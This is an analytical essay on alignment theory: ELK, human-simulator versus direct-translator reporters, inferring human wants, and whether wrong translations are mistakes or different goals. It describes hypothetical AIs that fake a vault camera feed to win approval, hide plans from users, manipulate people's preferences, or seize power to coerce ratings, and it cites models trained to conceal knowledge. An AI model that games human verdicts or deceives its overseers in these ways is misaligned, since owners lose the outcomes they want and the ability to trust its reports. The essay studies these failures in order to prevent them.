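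Real training has produced small cases of this. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) recall an early experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. The viewers sometimes rated it highly when it was only positioned between the ball and the camera. Wentworth imagines a much worse case, in which an AI shows people pictures from possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. They give low ranks to worlds where they see mass graves, usually in pictures of news reports, and the AI concludes that they want mass killings kept out of the news.

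### Two plans for one diamond

Suppose the AI that runs the vault is choosing between two plans, both too complicated for H to follow. Plan A guards the diamond. Plan B swaps the camera feed for a recording and leaves the diamond poorly protected. Under both plans, H wants the diamond to be in the vault, so $U_{\text{human}}$ is 1 if it is there and 0 if it is not.

As in the earlier example, H is 99.9% confident that the diamond is there when the screen shows it, and certain that it is gone when the screen shows a bare pedestal. The direct translator scores a plan by the chance that the diamond stays. The human simulator scores it by H's expected confidence that the diamond is there, which is $0.90 \times 0.999 \approx 0.899$ for Plan A and $0.99 \times 0.999 \approx 0.989$ for Plan B.

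| | Plan A: guard the diamond | Plan B: swap the feed |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the diamond stays | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Chance that the camera shows a diamond | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Score under the direct translator | **0.90** | 0.20 |
| Score under the human simulator | 0.899 | **0.989** |

The AI chooses Plan A when it uses the direct translator and Plan B when it uses the human simulator. Choosing Plan B lowers the diamond's chance of staying from 90% to 20%, even though the AI has the same want to serve and makes the same predictions in both cases.

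A more suspicious H would not change this. Let $b$ be H's confidence that the diamond is there on seeing one, and $c$ H's confidence on seeing a bare pedestal. Under the human simulator, Plan B beats Plan A by

$$(0.99b + 0.01c) - (0.90b + 0.10c) = 0.09\,(b - c)$$

This is positive whenever seeing a diamond makes H any more confident. Suspicion can help in other cases, such as an example from Lang and colleagues in which an AI has to install some software and can hide the error messages if the installation fails. A success leaves a message in the log and a hidden failure leaves the log blank, so hiding the errors is unattractive if the user distrusts blank logs. Plan B leaves no such clue, because it shows H exactly what a successful Plan A would show.

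### From de dicto service to ELK

The argument that de dicto service leads to ELK can now go into numbered steps. Two of them are much weaker than the rest.

1. An AI that serves H de dicto chooses actions by how well they would give H what H wants.
2. Some of H's wants concern latent variables in H's world model that H cannot always check.
3. The AI predicts the results of its actions in its own ontology, which differs from H's.
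4. Its choices therefore depend on some map τ from its ontology to H's.
5. To give H what H wants, and not just the appearance of it, τ has to agree with the direct translation wherever a disagreement would change what the AI does.
6. H's feedback fits the human simulator at least as well as the direct translator, and the AI's builders have no other way to select between them. **(Weak)**
7. The builders therefore need a new method that produces the direct translation.
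8. Any such method would be a solution to ELK. **(Weak)**

Wentworth argued for the claim about latent variables, Jenner argued that a map is needed, and Christiano and his co-authors argued that feedback fits both reporters. The links to Christiano's definition at the start and to ELK at the end are reconstructions, and neither has a published proof.

The builders would still have a problem if the AI's ontology matched H's, because a human simulator can emerge even when the AI and H share all their concepts. A critic might doubt that the ontologies differ, since a model that has learned from an enormous amount of human writing may share most of H's concepts, but that would only make translation easier.

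The claim that builders can rely only on feedback is easier to dispute. They might find the right concept already inside the network and connect the AI's goal to it, or the training method might happen to favour networks that use that concept. The argument works only if every such route fails or counts as a solution to ELK, and nobody has shown that.

The final step assumes that giving an AI the right translation is the same as getting it to report what it knows, but an AI might have the translation and still not report what it knows.

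### Could a model of human error replace the translation?

One reply to Jenner accepts his mathematics but denies that translation is a separate problem. People who rate a faked video highly are making a mistake. Economists and psychologists study human mistakes, so perhaps an AI could learn how people err and use their flawed behaviour to infer what they really want.

To state this more exactly, let a *planner* $d$ be whatever turns a person's wants into behaviour, including all their biases. H's behaviour is then $\pi = d(U_{\text{human}})$. A commenter on Jenner's argument observed that one can define a second planner that takes the AI's utility function as its input and produces the same behaviour. For each of H's states, choose one of the AI's states that translates to it, and call this choice σ. (The commenter used the inverse of τ, but τ discards detail and so usually has no exact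 inverse.) Then define $d'(U) = d(U \circ \sigma)$:

$$d'(U_{\text{AI}}) = d(U_{\text{human}} \circ \tau \circ \sigma) = d(U_{\text{human}}) = \pi$$

On this description, H wants the real diamond, in the AI's own terms, and has a bias towards praising videos that show one. There is no separate translation because $d'$ already includes it.

The algebra works as long as each of H's states has at least one counterpart in the AI's model. This condition would fail if, for example, H cared about ghosts and the AI's model had none. But the definition of $d'$ uses σ, and choosing σ correctly requires a correct τ. The alternative is to estimate the bias and the want together from H's behaviour, without starting from a translation.

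*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows why this is not enough. For any observed behaviour and any reward function, there is a planner that would produce that behaviour given that reward function. The proof is that a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce the observed behaviour. In the vault example, "H wants pictures of diamonds and rates them accurately" fits the ratings as well as "H wants diamonds and pictures sometimes fool H".

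Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the usual remedy, preferring simple explanations, also fails. Reversing both the planner and the reward in the correct pair gives a description in which H hates diamonds and always acts against H's own wishes. This description predicts identical behaviour and is only slightly longer. The observer therefore needs some assumption about what people value or how they err, which cannot come from behaviour alone. The argument about simplicity is only partly formal, because it depends on what counts as a reasonable language for measuring simplicity.

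Lang and Forré develop the reply further. They represent a history by a list of features in H's concepts. For each history $\xi$, $\lambda(\xi)$ gives the features it really has, and for each observation $o$, $\epsilon(o)$ gives the features H believes are present. H's values are a list of weights $r$, one per feature. The true value of a history is the weighted sum $\langle\lambda(\xi), r\rangle$, and H's feedback is $\langle\epsilon(o), r\rangle$. Someone who knows $\lambda$ and $\epsilon$ can recover the true values from mistaken feedback if they can build each $\lambda(\xi)$ by adding and subtracting multiples of the beliefs $\epsilon(o)$.

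Their condition is easy to apply to the vault. Let the two features be "a diamond is on the screen" and "a diamond is in the vault", with weights $r_1$ and $r_2$. To keep the numbers simple, let H be certain of what the screen shows:

- H sees a diamond on the screen, believes (1, 1) and gives a score of 1, so $r_1 + r_2 = 1$.
- H sees a bare pedestal, believes (0, 0) and gives a score of 0, which adds nothing.

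The AI cannot tell from this whether H values the picture or the diamond. A successful swap really has the features (1, 0), and no combination of (1, 1) and (0, 0) produces that. If H notices one clumsy swap, perhaps because the recording shows the wrong date, and gives it a 0, then H's belief about that swap is (1, 0), so $r_1 = 0$ and $r_2 = 1$. The AI can then give the right value even to swaps that H misses. Lang and Forré give a similar example in which a reviewer overlooks a security flaw in one piece of code but recognises one in another.

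This helps the reply, because H can miss some deceptions as long as H recognises some example of each kind of problem and the AI knows which examples H recognised. Lang and colleagues also found that small errors in the assumed human beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values, if the feedback would determine those values were the beliefs correct. In their tests on four small installation tasks with simulated human judges, a learner that took account of what the judge could see found the best policy in three tasks, once by luck, and ordinary RLHF found it in none.

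But λ is the direct translation, and ε is what a human simulator would compute. Modelling human error in this way requires both maps, while Jenner's argument required only one. Jenner answered the reply by saying that anyone who had the translation should probably use it for ELK instead of modelling human psychology.

### Is the problem an idle one?

The commenter who proposed the second planner also compared the translation problem to a no-free-lunch theorem. Such theorems show that no learning algorithm beats any other on average across all possible problems. The actual world is much more orderly than a random one, so every useful learning system gets round these theorems, and its designers learn little from thinking about how. Perhaps training a good enough model will also produce the right translation without anyone designing it.

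Jenner accepted that it might. He added that people stopped worrying about no-free-lunch theorems after seeing many systems generalise well, and he didn't think there was comparable evidence about translation.

A no-free-lunch theorem gives no reason to expect any particular failure, and in practice more data usually helps. Here, however, the likely failure is known in advance, and the ratings reward it. In the model of Lang and colleagues, unlimited data leads RLHF to the human simulator because some of the data includes praise for things that only look good. Plan B would still be rare if AIs could seldom find ways to look better than they are, so the commenter may be right about many ordinary tasks.

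Thinking about translation separately also changed Jenner's plans. He had expected a very good science of human irrationality, though hard to achieve, to be enough to specify an AI's goal, but he became sceptical when he noticed that the result would still be in human terms.

### Using a translation without reporting it

The dealer could recognise that the ring is the wrong one, keep searching, and put the right one aside without mentioning hallmarks. Similarly, an AI could guard the diamond because its goal tracks the diamond, yet be unable to tell anyone where the diamond is.

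Acting needs less from a translation than reporting does. To choose between plans, the AI needs only $U_{\text{human}} \circ \tau$, which gives one number per state. If H doesn't care which shelf the diamond is on, the AI can ignore the shelf when choosing a plan, but a reporter has to answer if H asks about it. Under Friedl and colleagues' definition of ELK, a solution has to produce an agent that takes questions as input and answers all of them honestly, so an AI that only guards diamonds doesn't qualify.

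Lang and Forré sketch a method that uses a translation implicitly. A capable model turns whatever it reads into a long list of internal features. The trainers show it only what H saw, and fit a set of weights so that the weighted features reproduce H's ratings. Then they let the model read the full record of events and apply the same weights. For this to work, there has to be a linear map from the model's features to H's that also turns the model's reading of each observation into H's beliefs about it. The map only has to exist, and the trainers never find it or ask the model a question. Lang and Forré say that getting the model to misread observations in the same way as H is especially speculative. They suggest prompting it to think like a typical human evaluator, or using an earlier, less capable version of it.

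Existing language models can also use knowledge without reporting it, at least when researchers train them to. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński (2025) studied models that had learned to apply a piece of knowledge in their answers while denying that they had it. One model gave answers suited to a female user but would not admit to knowing that the user was a woman when asked. Because these models were concealing the knowledge on purpose, the study doesn't show how often this would happen in ordinary training.

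A good reporter would let H take over the third step and reject Plan B, as in the original SmartVault proposal. The reporter would have to be very reliable, because a search through enough plans may find one of the rare cases in which it answers wrongly.

So the word "requires" covers two claims. The first is that for H to get what H wants, the AI's choices must fit a correct translation wherever an incorrect one would change them. This follows from the type argument, and an AI could satisfy it by luck, with no reporter and no theory of ELK. The second is that for H or the AI's builders to have good reason to believe the AI's choices do fit, they must be able to distinguish a system that would choose Plan A from one that would choose Plan B, which they can't do from the picture on the screen. A reporter they could trust would let them do this. A training method with a proof behind it, or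 a way of inspecting the AI's goal directly, might too. Either would have to overcome the difficulty that makes ELK hard, but wouldn't necessarily produce an AI that answers questions.

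## Whether wants themselves can be simulated instead of translated

We have assumed so far that the AI knows exactly what H wants. If it doesn't, it has to work out H's wants from what H says and does, and the natural tool is a model that predicts H. But a predictive model of H is also the core of the human simulator, which is wrong about the diamond whenever H is. Would a model that predicts H be wrong about H's wants in the same way?

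The diamond's location is a fact about the vault, and H's opinion is at best evidence of it, so an AI with better evidence can ignore that opinion. But because what H wants is a fact about H's mind, even a direct translator would need some model of that mind to discover it. Christiano and colleagues already rely on predicted human answers to settle what words mean.

So a model of H is part of the correct answer here, not a rival to it, but it can produce more than one answer. When asked what H wants, a strict human simulator gives H's own opinion, which is correct only if H is right about what H wants.

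### The want, the statement and the verdict

Three quantities are easy to run together:

- The *want* is what H actually wants, in Christiano's idealised sense.
- The *statement* is what H would say if someone asked beforehand.
- The *verdict* is what H would judge afterwards about whether the want was satisfied.

Philosophers have independent reasons for distinguishing the want from the verdict. Shaw (2020), in *Desire and Satisfaction*, argues that there are several concepts of satisfaction, and *Desire's Own Reasons* distinguishes subjective satisfaction from the satisfaction of a desire. H can get what H wanted and feel disappointed, or feel content without getting it.

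| Case | Want | Statement | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine errand: the AI buys oranges | oranges | "oranges" | satisfied |
| Misdescribed want: H is lonely, asks for a week alone in a cabin and gets it | company | "some peace and quiet" | disappointed |
| Outcome that only looks right: the AI fakes the camera feed and the diamond is gone | the diamond in the vault | "the diamond in the vault" | satisfied, wrongly |
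| Want formed on a false belief: H wrongly thinks a firm lets its staff work from home, and the AI gets H a job there | that job, but only because of the belief | "that job" | satisfied until H learns the rule |
| Want the AI has changed: the AI turns H into a conspiracy theorist | no conspiracy videos before, many after | depends on when the AI asks | satisfied, by the new want |

All three agree on the errand. In the cabin, the verdict shows that the statement is bad, although H may blame the damp. In the vault, the statement is right and the verdict is wrong. An AI that always trusted the statement, or always trusted the verdict, would therefore fail in one of these cases.

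Trusting the verdict more than the statement does help when the truth later becomes known. *RLHS* (2025) tests a version of RLHF in which evaluators see simulated future outcomes before they judge an AI's advice. In simulations of three consultancy tasks and in experiments with people, this served users considerably better than training on immediate feedback. The method could catch the mistake about the job, because H would soon find out the firm's rules. It would not help with the vault if the simulated future only contained more footage of a diamond.

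### How far people are authorities on their wants

If people always knew their own wants, a person's statement of a want would be enough to identify it. Most philosophers think people have privileged access to their own minds, but few if any now think people are infallible about all their mental states. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003), perhaps the most widely accepted view is that self-knowledge is more secure than other empirical knowledge, though not certain. In the encyclopedia's example, Kate trusts her mother but believes she doesn't, because her therapist told her so.

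Wants are harder to know than pains because a desire consists at least partly in dispositions to act, reason and feel in certain ways, and a person can't observe all of these by looking inward. The philosopher Krista Lawlor gives the example of Katherine, who is standing by her son's crib when the words "have another" come into her head. They could express a real longing or an idle daydream. She imagines holding a newborn, notices that this makes her happy, and infers that she wants another child. If Lawlor is right, Katherine interprets herself much as an outsider would, but with better evidence, because only she has access to her thoughts and feelings.

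People can often find out what they believe by looking at the world. Someone asked whether they think it will rain looks at the sky. Webber (2016), in *Knowing One's Own Desires*, argues that no equally simple method works for wants. Considering what would be good doesn't work, because a person may decide that cycling to work would be better and still want to drive. Considering what would be attractive works better, but it relies on desires the person must already know about. Webber, following Jean-Paul Sartre, proposes that desires affect how the world appears to a person, and that the person can learn about their desires by attending to that appearance. This would give H a source of knowledge that nobody else has.

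The best-known experimental evidence against self-knowledge concerns the reasons for a preference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson found in 1977 that people who chose one of several identical products explained their choice by its quality, although its position seems to have been the cause. Wilson later accepted that the argument does not apply to responses with conscious causes. Even so, an AI that generalises from H's explanations might spend H's money on quality that H has never cared about.

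People may also know what they want but be bad at writing it down. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, compared prompts that people wrote for an AI with choices that the same people made. Two choices were enough to predict as well as a prompt. Much of the difference between the two methods came from people's difficulty in turning preferences into prompts, and it was largest among those who more often violated the standard theory of choice under risk. Participants also misjudged which method was more accurate, and often picked the worse one. An AI should therefore give H's statement a lot of weight, but shouldn't treat it as conclusive when it can also observe H's choices.

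### Milk, but not that milk

Even a true statement leaves a great deal out. In an example from Grant and Phillips-Brown, in *Getting what you want*, Millie is eating a cookie and says that she wants to drink some milk. The only milk in the refrigerator is spoiled, and she leaves it there. On a common view of desire, someone who wants to drink milk has a desire that is satisfied whenever they drink milk. Delia Graff Fara had already rejected a similar view because of intuitions about cases like this one. Grant and Phillips-Brown argue instead from what Millie is disposed to do:

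1. If Millie had a desire that any milk would satisfy, she would be disposed to do whatever she believed would get her some milk to drink.
2. Millie wants to drink milk.
3. She is not disposed to drink the spoiled milk, although she believes it is the only milk available.
4. So she wants to drink milk, but has no desire that just any milk would satisfy.

The reply that Millie was speaking loosely doesn't work, because she wants milk and also wants fresh milk, just as someone who lives in the Marais also lives in Paris. She wouldn't have to take her words back if pressed, unlike Brigitte, who says she lives in Paris but lives just outside it.

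Another reply is that Millie *is* disposed to drink any milk, but a separate desire not to be sick stops her. This is harder to dismiss, but an assistant fetching milk doesn't need to settle it. Whether freshness is part of Millie's desire for milk or belongs to a different desire, the assistant can't tell from the word "milk" which carton to bring.

An AI with a good model of Millie can simulate her to predict how she would answer a question that nobody has asked her, such as whether spoiled milk would do. It can repeat this for thousands of conditions she has never thought about. The predicted answers reveal much more about what she wants than her original statement does.

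### What behaviour leaves open

An AI might try to infer H's wants from everything H does, to avoid relying on H's opinions. Christiano tests this idea with the "easy goal inference problem". Suppose the AI has unlimited computing power and a table of what H would do after any sequence of observations. It has to find any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what H wants. Christiano considers this problem wide open even with these advantages.

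A perfect model of H's behaviour reproduces H's mistakes, so an AI that follows it does only as well as H. To do better, the AI needs to know which parts of H's behaviour are mistakes. Christiano therefore calls the model of H's mistakes "the main affair". A crude one is good enough for driving from one place to another, where people behave almost rationally, but probably not for designing a city.

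The result of Armstrong and Mindermann, that any reward function fits any behaviour given a suitable planner, is easy to see in a small case. Suppose H always takes oranges over apples. Two descriptions of H are:

- H values oranges at 1 and apples at 0, and takes whichever fruit H values **most**.
- H values oranges at −1 and apples at 0, and takes whichever fruit H values **least**.

Watching H in more shops will not distinguish them, because they predict the same choice every time. Armstrong and Mindermann also apply an earlier theorem to show how badly an AI can do when it doesn't know H's reward function. *Regret* is how far a course of action falls short of the best one available. Whatever the AI does, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest regret possible.

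Milder ambiguities remain even if the AI knows how H plans. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out a theorem about an agent whose planning method is known. Let $\Phi(s)$ be any bounded function of the state $s$, and let $\beta$ be the weight the agent gives to the next step relative to the present one. Adding

$$\Phi(s)-\beta\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(s')]$$

to the agent's reward, where $s'$ is the next state, leaves its behaviour unchanged. It works like an advance that the agent later repays. For a fully rational agent, observers could remove this kind of ambiguity by watching it in enough different environments, but that does not help with the two descriptions of H.

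Behaviour doesn't determine beliefs either. H may apply to a firm because H wants to work from home and thinks the firm allows it, or because H wants to work in an office and thinks the firm insists on it. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies how much an agent's behaviour leaves undetermined about its model of the world.

People constantly attribute wants to one another, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what humans tend to value and what counts as a mistake. An AI trained to imitate such judgements could take on the same assumptions, but only because its developers had decided to treat those judgements as correct.

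In both goal inference and ELK, the data fit a bad answer as well as a good one. But in ELK the AI already has the information, and the two reporters disagree about a room that someone could in principle enter and check. In goal inference, the rival descriptions of H agree about everything H would ever do or say. Christiano suspects that progress in cognitive science might show that the question of what H wants was not well defined. An AI could therefore honestly report everything it knew and still have no definite answer to that question.

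Looking inside H's head might help identify what H wants. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who is playing poker against Bob and decides to call. She may want his money and have judged from her cards that she will win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have judged from his confidence that he has the better hand. An observer who could read the procedure in her brain could tell whether it used her cards or Bob's confidence, but only if the observer knew which parts of the procedure represented each. Working that out is also a translation problem, but for Alice's brain instead of the AI's network.

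### Wants that the AI has changed

Bob, the conspiracy theorist in the table, comes from *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024). At first, Bob wants an AI never to show him conspiracy videos, even if he later becomes a conspiracy theorist. If he becomes one, he will want the AI to always show them. The first video scores −100 by his original preferences, and each later one scores +100 by his new ones. An AI that adds up Bob's reactions as they occur will show him the videos whenever it plans over more than two steps.

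Judging everything by Bob's initial preferences avoids this, but if he starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the AI will keep him that way. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding whose preferences count. Each either encouraged influence that seems undesirable or was so cautious that in many settings the AI would do nothing. They also point out that the same mathematical model can describe a different story in which the influence seems welcome. So even complete knowledge of how Bob's preferences change might not settle which of his preferences the AI should serve.

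The content of some wants settles this question. Shaw discusses desires that Derek Parfit called implicitly conditional on their own persistence. Someone who wants to go swimming tomorrow may want this only if they still feel like it then. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice makes the opposite kind of request, telling her assistant to refuse *any* future requests for unhealthy food. An assistant trained to maximise her eventual satisfaction could soothe her worries about health until she happily ate badly. Her want, her statement and her verdict would then all agree, as they do on a routine errand, but only because the AI had changed all three.

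We can't tell from behaviour whether this has happened. Bob may now want conspiracy videos, or he may still want none and the AI has overridden him. His viewing habits fit both descriptions. Armstrong and Mindermann define overriding as putting people in situations where their behaviour serves their reward function badly. Applying this definition requires already having chosen a reward function, and they admit that it also counts an AI as overriding people when it fails to make them perfectly rational.

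*Constructive Alignment* proposes limits on how far and how fast a system may shift someone's preferences, compared with how they would have developed under a reference policy. Such limits would contain the damage without requiring anyone to decide which preferences are the real ones, though someone still has to choose the reference policy.

Christiano and colleagues consider a subtler case, in which a brilliant marketer shows H a ten-second advertisement and five years later H decides to spend their time making paperclips. H can look back over those years and find nothing wrong. Narrow ELK would not expose the trick, because it cannot distinguish a clever plan that works for reasons H doesn't understand from random noise. They suggest considering all the advertisements that H would have been equally happy to see. Nearly every version of H who saw a different one would dislike the paperclip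 plan, so the AI should not treat it as what H wants. They call this their best guess and say it needs much more work.

### Where the split returns

A human simulator is good at predicting H's statement and H's verdict, because H would say or think both. How well it predicts H's want depends on what the AI tells the simulated H.

Suppose a carton of milk looks and smells fine but is contaminated. The AI's simulated Millie accepts the milk if she is only shown the carton, but refuses it if the AI tells her it is contaminated. Her want is the same in both cases and the simulation represents it correctly, but the AI needs the second answer. To get it, the AI has to translate what it knows about the milk into her concepts.

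In the earlier notation, a model of H can supply $U_{\text{human}}$, as far as H's wants are settled and H knows them. For an outcome $s'$ in the AI's world model, the want and the verdict then correspond to

$$\text{want: } U_{\text{human}}\big(\tau_{\text{direct}}(s')\big) \qquad \text{verdict: } U_{\text{human}}\big(\tau_{\text{simulator}}(s')\big)$$

The simulator correctly predicts the operator's verdict, but that verdict doesn't always match what the operator wants. In the vault example, a faked camera feed would win the operator's approval without giving them what they want, so an AI that chooses actions by predicted verdict favors faking the feed.

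Simulating wants also requires translation, but at an earlier stage. To find out what H would want if H were better informed, the AI has to give the simulated H the facts about the firm in terms that H understands. If the relevant fact were about hallmarks or transistors, explaining it would take the same kind of translation as an honest report. The AI also has to describe its own influence on Bob before the simulated Bob can object to it.

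Christiano and colleagues sketch how narrow ELK could guide a powerful AI by combining simulation with translation. The AI predicts what possible future versions of H would say they want, and H uses ELK to check that those people are as they appear before trusting them with the decision.

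## When a wrong translation is a mistake and when it is a different goal

Someone who accepts Christiano's definition might reply that none of these difficulties concern alignment. If an aligned AI can be wrong about fruit, it can be wrong about diamonds too:

1. An AI is intent-aligned if it is trying to do what H wants.
2. An AI can try to do what H wants and still be wrong about what would satisfy H.
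3. An AI that uses a bad translation is wrong about what would satisfy H.
4. So an AI that uses a bad translation can still be intent-aligned, and nobody has to solve ELK to build an intent-aligned AI.

Christiano accepts the first two steps. *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* allows an aligned AI to make even moral and psychological errors.

The argument matters in practice only if a bad motive is more dangerous than incompetence. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2018 that it is. An AI that is trying to help will make mistakes, but he thought these were much less likely than a bad motive to cause something like human extinction. He also pointed out that people can be well-motivated helpers, whereas nobody can write down exactly what the best behaviour would be. Wei Dai disagreed about the danger, because he thought some problems of competence were crucial and urgent, such as helping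 people to understand their own values and protecting those values from manipulation by other AIs. Christiano partly agreed, and said he shouldn't have called the problems outside his definition less urgent, because a definition should not settle what people work on.

The third step is the weak one, because almost any goal counts as serving H's wants under some translation, as Jenner's equation showed. If every bad translation were an honest mistake, hardly any AI could be misaligned. The argument needs a way to tell an AI that has misunderstood what H wants from one that has a different goal.

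### How bad can an honest mistake be?

Dai challenged Christiano on this point by imagining an AI that uses a hand-written algorithm to infer what its user wants. The algorithm generally works well, but it fails to infer that the user objects to "mindcrime", so the AI commits it. Mindcrime means harming simulated minds, which some people think could suffer if the simulation were detailed enough. Dai said that without knowing Christiano's intended reading, he would have described this AI as trying to do something its user doesn't want. He asked, if Christiano called this AI aligned, which errors would be severe enough for it to stop counting as "trying".

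Christiano replied that the AI was trying to do what the user wanted and had made a moral error. He contrasted this AI with one that secretly plots to kill everyone. The second AI is misaligned because it knows the user doesn't want this, which is why it keeps the plot secret. He added that an AI could in principle kill everyone, even secretly, through an honest mistake, and that any sensible definition of alignment would have to allow for this.

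Dai proposed measuring alignment by how much of the achievable value an AI would secure with unlimited computing power. Christiano objected that this would not measure how the AI behaves with the computing power it has. He came closest to a formula with a property he called asymptotic alignment, which an AI has if it would make the best decisions by the operator's preferences given unlimited computation and perfect information about the operator. He had no formal definition of alignment itself, and suspected there might be no sharp line between success and failure.

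### Would the AI change course?

Christiano's contrast suggests a test, though he did not state it as one. The plotting AI predicts that the user would object to its plan, so it hides the plan to avoid getting caught. The same prediction would stop a well-meaning assistant from carrying out the plan.

An AI's own model might represent H as having a false belief about a plan's outcome, and predict that H would withdraw approval on learning the truth. If the AI then changes course, any earlier preference for the plan was a mistake. If it doesn't, it is aiming at H's verdict, or at some further goal that H's approval helps it reach.

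The approval condition exists because some deceptions are harmless. For example, an AI that helps H's friends arrange a surprise party represents H as having a false belief about Saturday evening. But it also predicts that H will be delighted, so continuing to help is not evidence of a bad motive.

The test does not depend on how bad the result is, which gives one answer to Dai's question. The AI that commits mindcrime is mistaken if it would stop on realising that its user objects. But Dai's example leaves open whether the hand-written algorithm could ever use that information. If it could not, the AI would fail the test, because it would keep serving the algorithm's output even while predicting that the user would be horrified. It would also fail Christiano's asymptotic version, since perfect information about the user would not improve its decisions.

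The original apples case is a poor example of the difference between an AI that serves H's wants and one that aims only at H's verdict. Once told that H prefers oranges, both will buy oranges, the second because H will look in the bag. They would act differently if H wanted unsprayed oranges and the AI discovered that the shop had labeled sprayed ones "unsprayed". An AI that serves H's wants wouldn't buy them, but one that aims at H's verdict would, because H will read the label and be pleased.

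The swapped camera feed works the same way. An AI fails the test if it carries out Plan B while predicting that H will mistake a recording for the diamond and would be furious to find out. The predicted fury is strong evidence that H wants more than the comfort of seeing a diamond, even if the AI sincerely believes otherwise. An AI that was trying to do what H wants would use that evidence to correct its belief, but this one uses it only to decide what to hide.

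An AI with no concept of tampering might have learned only that a certain sequence of actions leads to a steady picture of a diamond, not why. Then it doesn't represent H as deceived, and if it would drop the plan on learning about the recording, it has made an honest mistake. Alternatively, it might represent the wiring, the stored video and the path of the signal without having any single variable for "tampering". If it can predict that H would object after seeing where the signal comes from, it has all the information that the test requires, so lacking that variable doesn't excuse it. An AI that cannot represent H's beliefs at all falls outside the test. *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* allows for such cases, and says that it may be meaningless to ask whether a very weak system is aligned.

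H's verdict can also differ from what H wants even when H has no false beliefs. Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI called Cakey, trained to bake cakes that people score from 1 to 10. Once it is clever enough, it seizes power and forces everyone to rate its cakes as 10s forever, though nobody is fooled about the cakes. To cover coercion, the test must therefore also check whether the AI changes course when it predicts that H would object if free to do so.

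### Why the label matters

Calling a failure a mistake suggests how to fix it. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) draw nearly the same line as the test in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which sets out Google DeepMind's approach. In their terms, an AI is misaligned when it knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent. It makes a mistake when it causes harm unknowingly, as when an AI that runs a power grid overloads a line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance. They leave mistakes out of their plan because they expect ordinary safety engineering to handle most of them. The remedies they list are more capable AI, avoiding the highest-stakes situations, automatic checks on the AI's actions, and gradual deployment.

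These remedies suit an AI that swaps the feed out of ignorance much better than one that aims at H's verdict. More capability would make the second AI better at predicting what H will fail to notice. It would pass a trial period, since H would see a diamond every morning, and a check based on human judgement would approve Plan B for the same reason. Keeping it away from high stakes would limit the damage, but only by giving up on the tasks for which people most want help. So even if someone classes the human simulator as incompetent, the usual remedies for incompetence would not fix it.

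Shah and colleagues also use "know" so broadly that it covers a model with an "instinctive" bias and a model that training has taught to sincerely believe that the developer is wrong and some harmful action is good. The second model might be trying to do good by its own lights, but it still isn't trying to do what the developer wants, so their category and Christiano's agree on this case. It is harder to say whether the model with the instinctive bias is trying to do what the developer wants.

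### Comparison with ELK's standard

In ELK, Christiano and colleagues separate ignorance from failure by requiring that a model never give an answer when it unambiguously knows that another answer is better.

One sign of such knowledge is that the model's predictions would have been much worse if its answer had been true. Suppose a moth flies past the pedestal tonight, and the predictor predicts a video without the moth. A live camera would show the moth, so the predictor is relying on the feed being a recording. If the reporter then says the feed is live, its answer contradicts something the predictor was relying on.

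Both standards excuse an AI that lacks the relevant information, and neither excuses one that has it and uses it. But ELK's standard applies to answers, while the change-of-course test applies to actions:

| Case | Change-of-course test | ELK's standard |
|---|---|---|
| Buys apples, wrongly thinking that H likes them | mistake | met |
| Swaps the feed with no information about the recording | mistake | met |
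| Swaps the feed, predicts that H would object, and says that all is well | different goal | broken |
| Swaps the feed, predicts that H would object, and admits it when asked | different goal | met |
| Guards the diamond but knowingly says that it has gone | serves this want | broken |

An AI that admits to the swap has a bad goal, but it is less dangerous to an owner who asks before approving plans. A solution to ELK could therefore protect H without changing the AI's goal.

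The standards also differ on vague concepts. Christiano and colleagues consider people who think that influenza comes from miasma, or bad air, and an AI that knows about viruses. If ten guests catch influenza at a party, the AI may say that miasma was present, because something real causes the pattern that people call miasma. It should not say so if somebody poisoned the guests. But they would not count a wrong answer as a failure of ELK, because the idea of miasma is too vague to make any answer clearly wrong. The change-of-course test can still give a result. If H asks for a house free of miasma, and the AI filters out viruses and predicts that H would be grateful to learn why, the AI has no reason to change course.

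A mistake is hardest to distinguish from a different goal when one part of an AI has information that another part doesn't use. A man who leaves home with the stove on may know that he lit it, but his motives are fine, since he will turn back if reminded. An AI might similarly have all the facts about the recording somewhere in its network and choose Plan B because it didn't use them in making the choice. It would still count as knowing those facts by ELK's signs of knowledge. It also fails the test as stated if its model already contains H's false belief and likely objection, though it would pass a more lenient version in which somebody reminds it first.

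The argument from competence still applies here, because a well-meaning but absent-minded AI could use a bad translation, fail ELK's standard and still be aligned in Christiano's sense. That is believable for a modest system, but less so as the AI gets better at predicting H. An AI that chooses plans by predicting how H will react to a video could use the same model of H to predict H's reaction to the truth. If it never does so, even when a lot depends on the answer, its bad translation starts to look like the result of a different goal rather than absent-mindedness.

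To apply the test to a real AI, someone would first have to find out whether its model represents H as deceived. The AI may store this knowledge in variables that nobody can read. Christiano's definition doesn't require solving ELK, but anyone checking whether a capable AI meets it will run into that problem.

### What feedback can and cannot select

Perhaps builders could skip the checking if training reliably produced the right motive. Let $W(a)$ be how well an action $a$ gives H what H wants, and $V(a)$ the verdict that H will reach. Two equally capable AIs choose

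$$a_W = \arg\max_a W(a) \qquad\text{and}\qquad a_V = \arg\max_a V(a)$$

If the reward in training is H's verdict, then

$$V(a_V) \ge V(a_W)$$

in every situation, simply because $a_V$ is the action with the highest verdict. The two AIs earn the same wherever H can check the result, since the best way to look good there is to do well. Where they earn different amounts, the AI that aims at the verdict always earns more. With the earlier figures, a chance to swap the feed is worth about 0.09 in expected approval. If one training situation in 1,000 offers such a chance, the average advantage is only 0.00009, but no amount of this feedback will turn it into a disadvantage.

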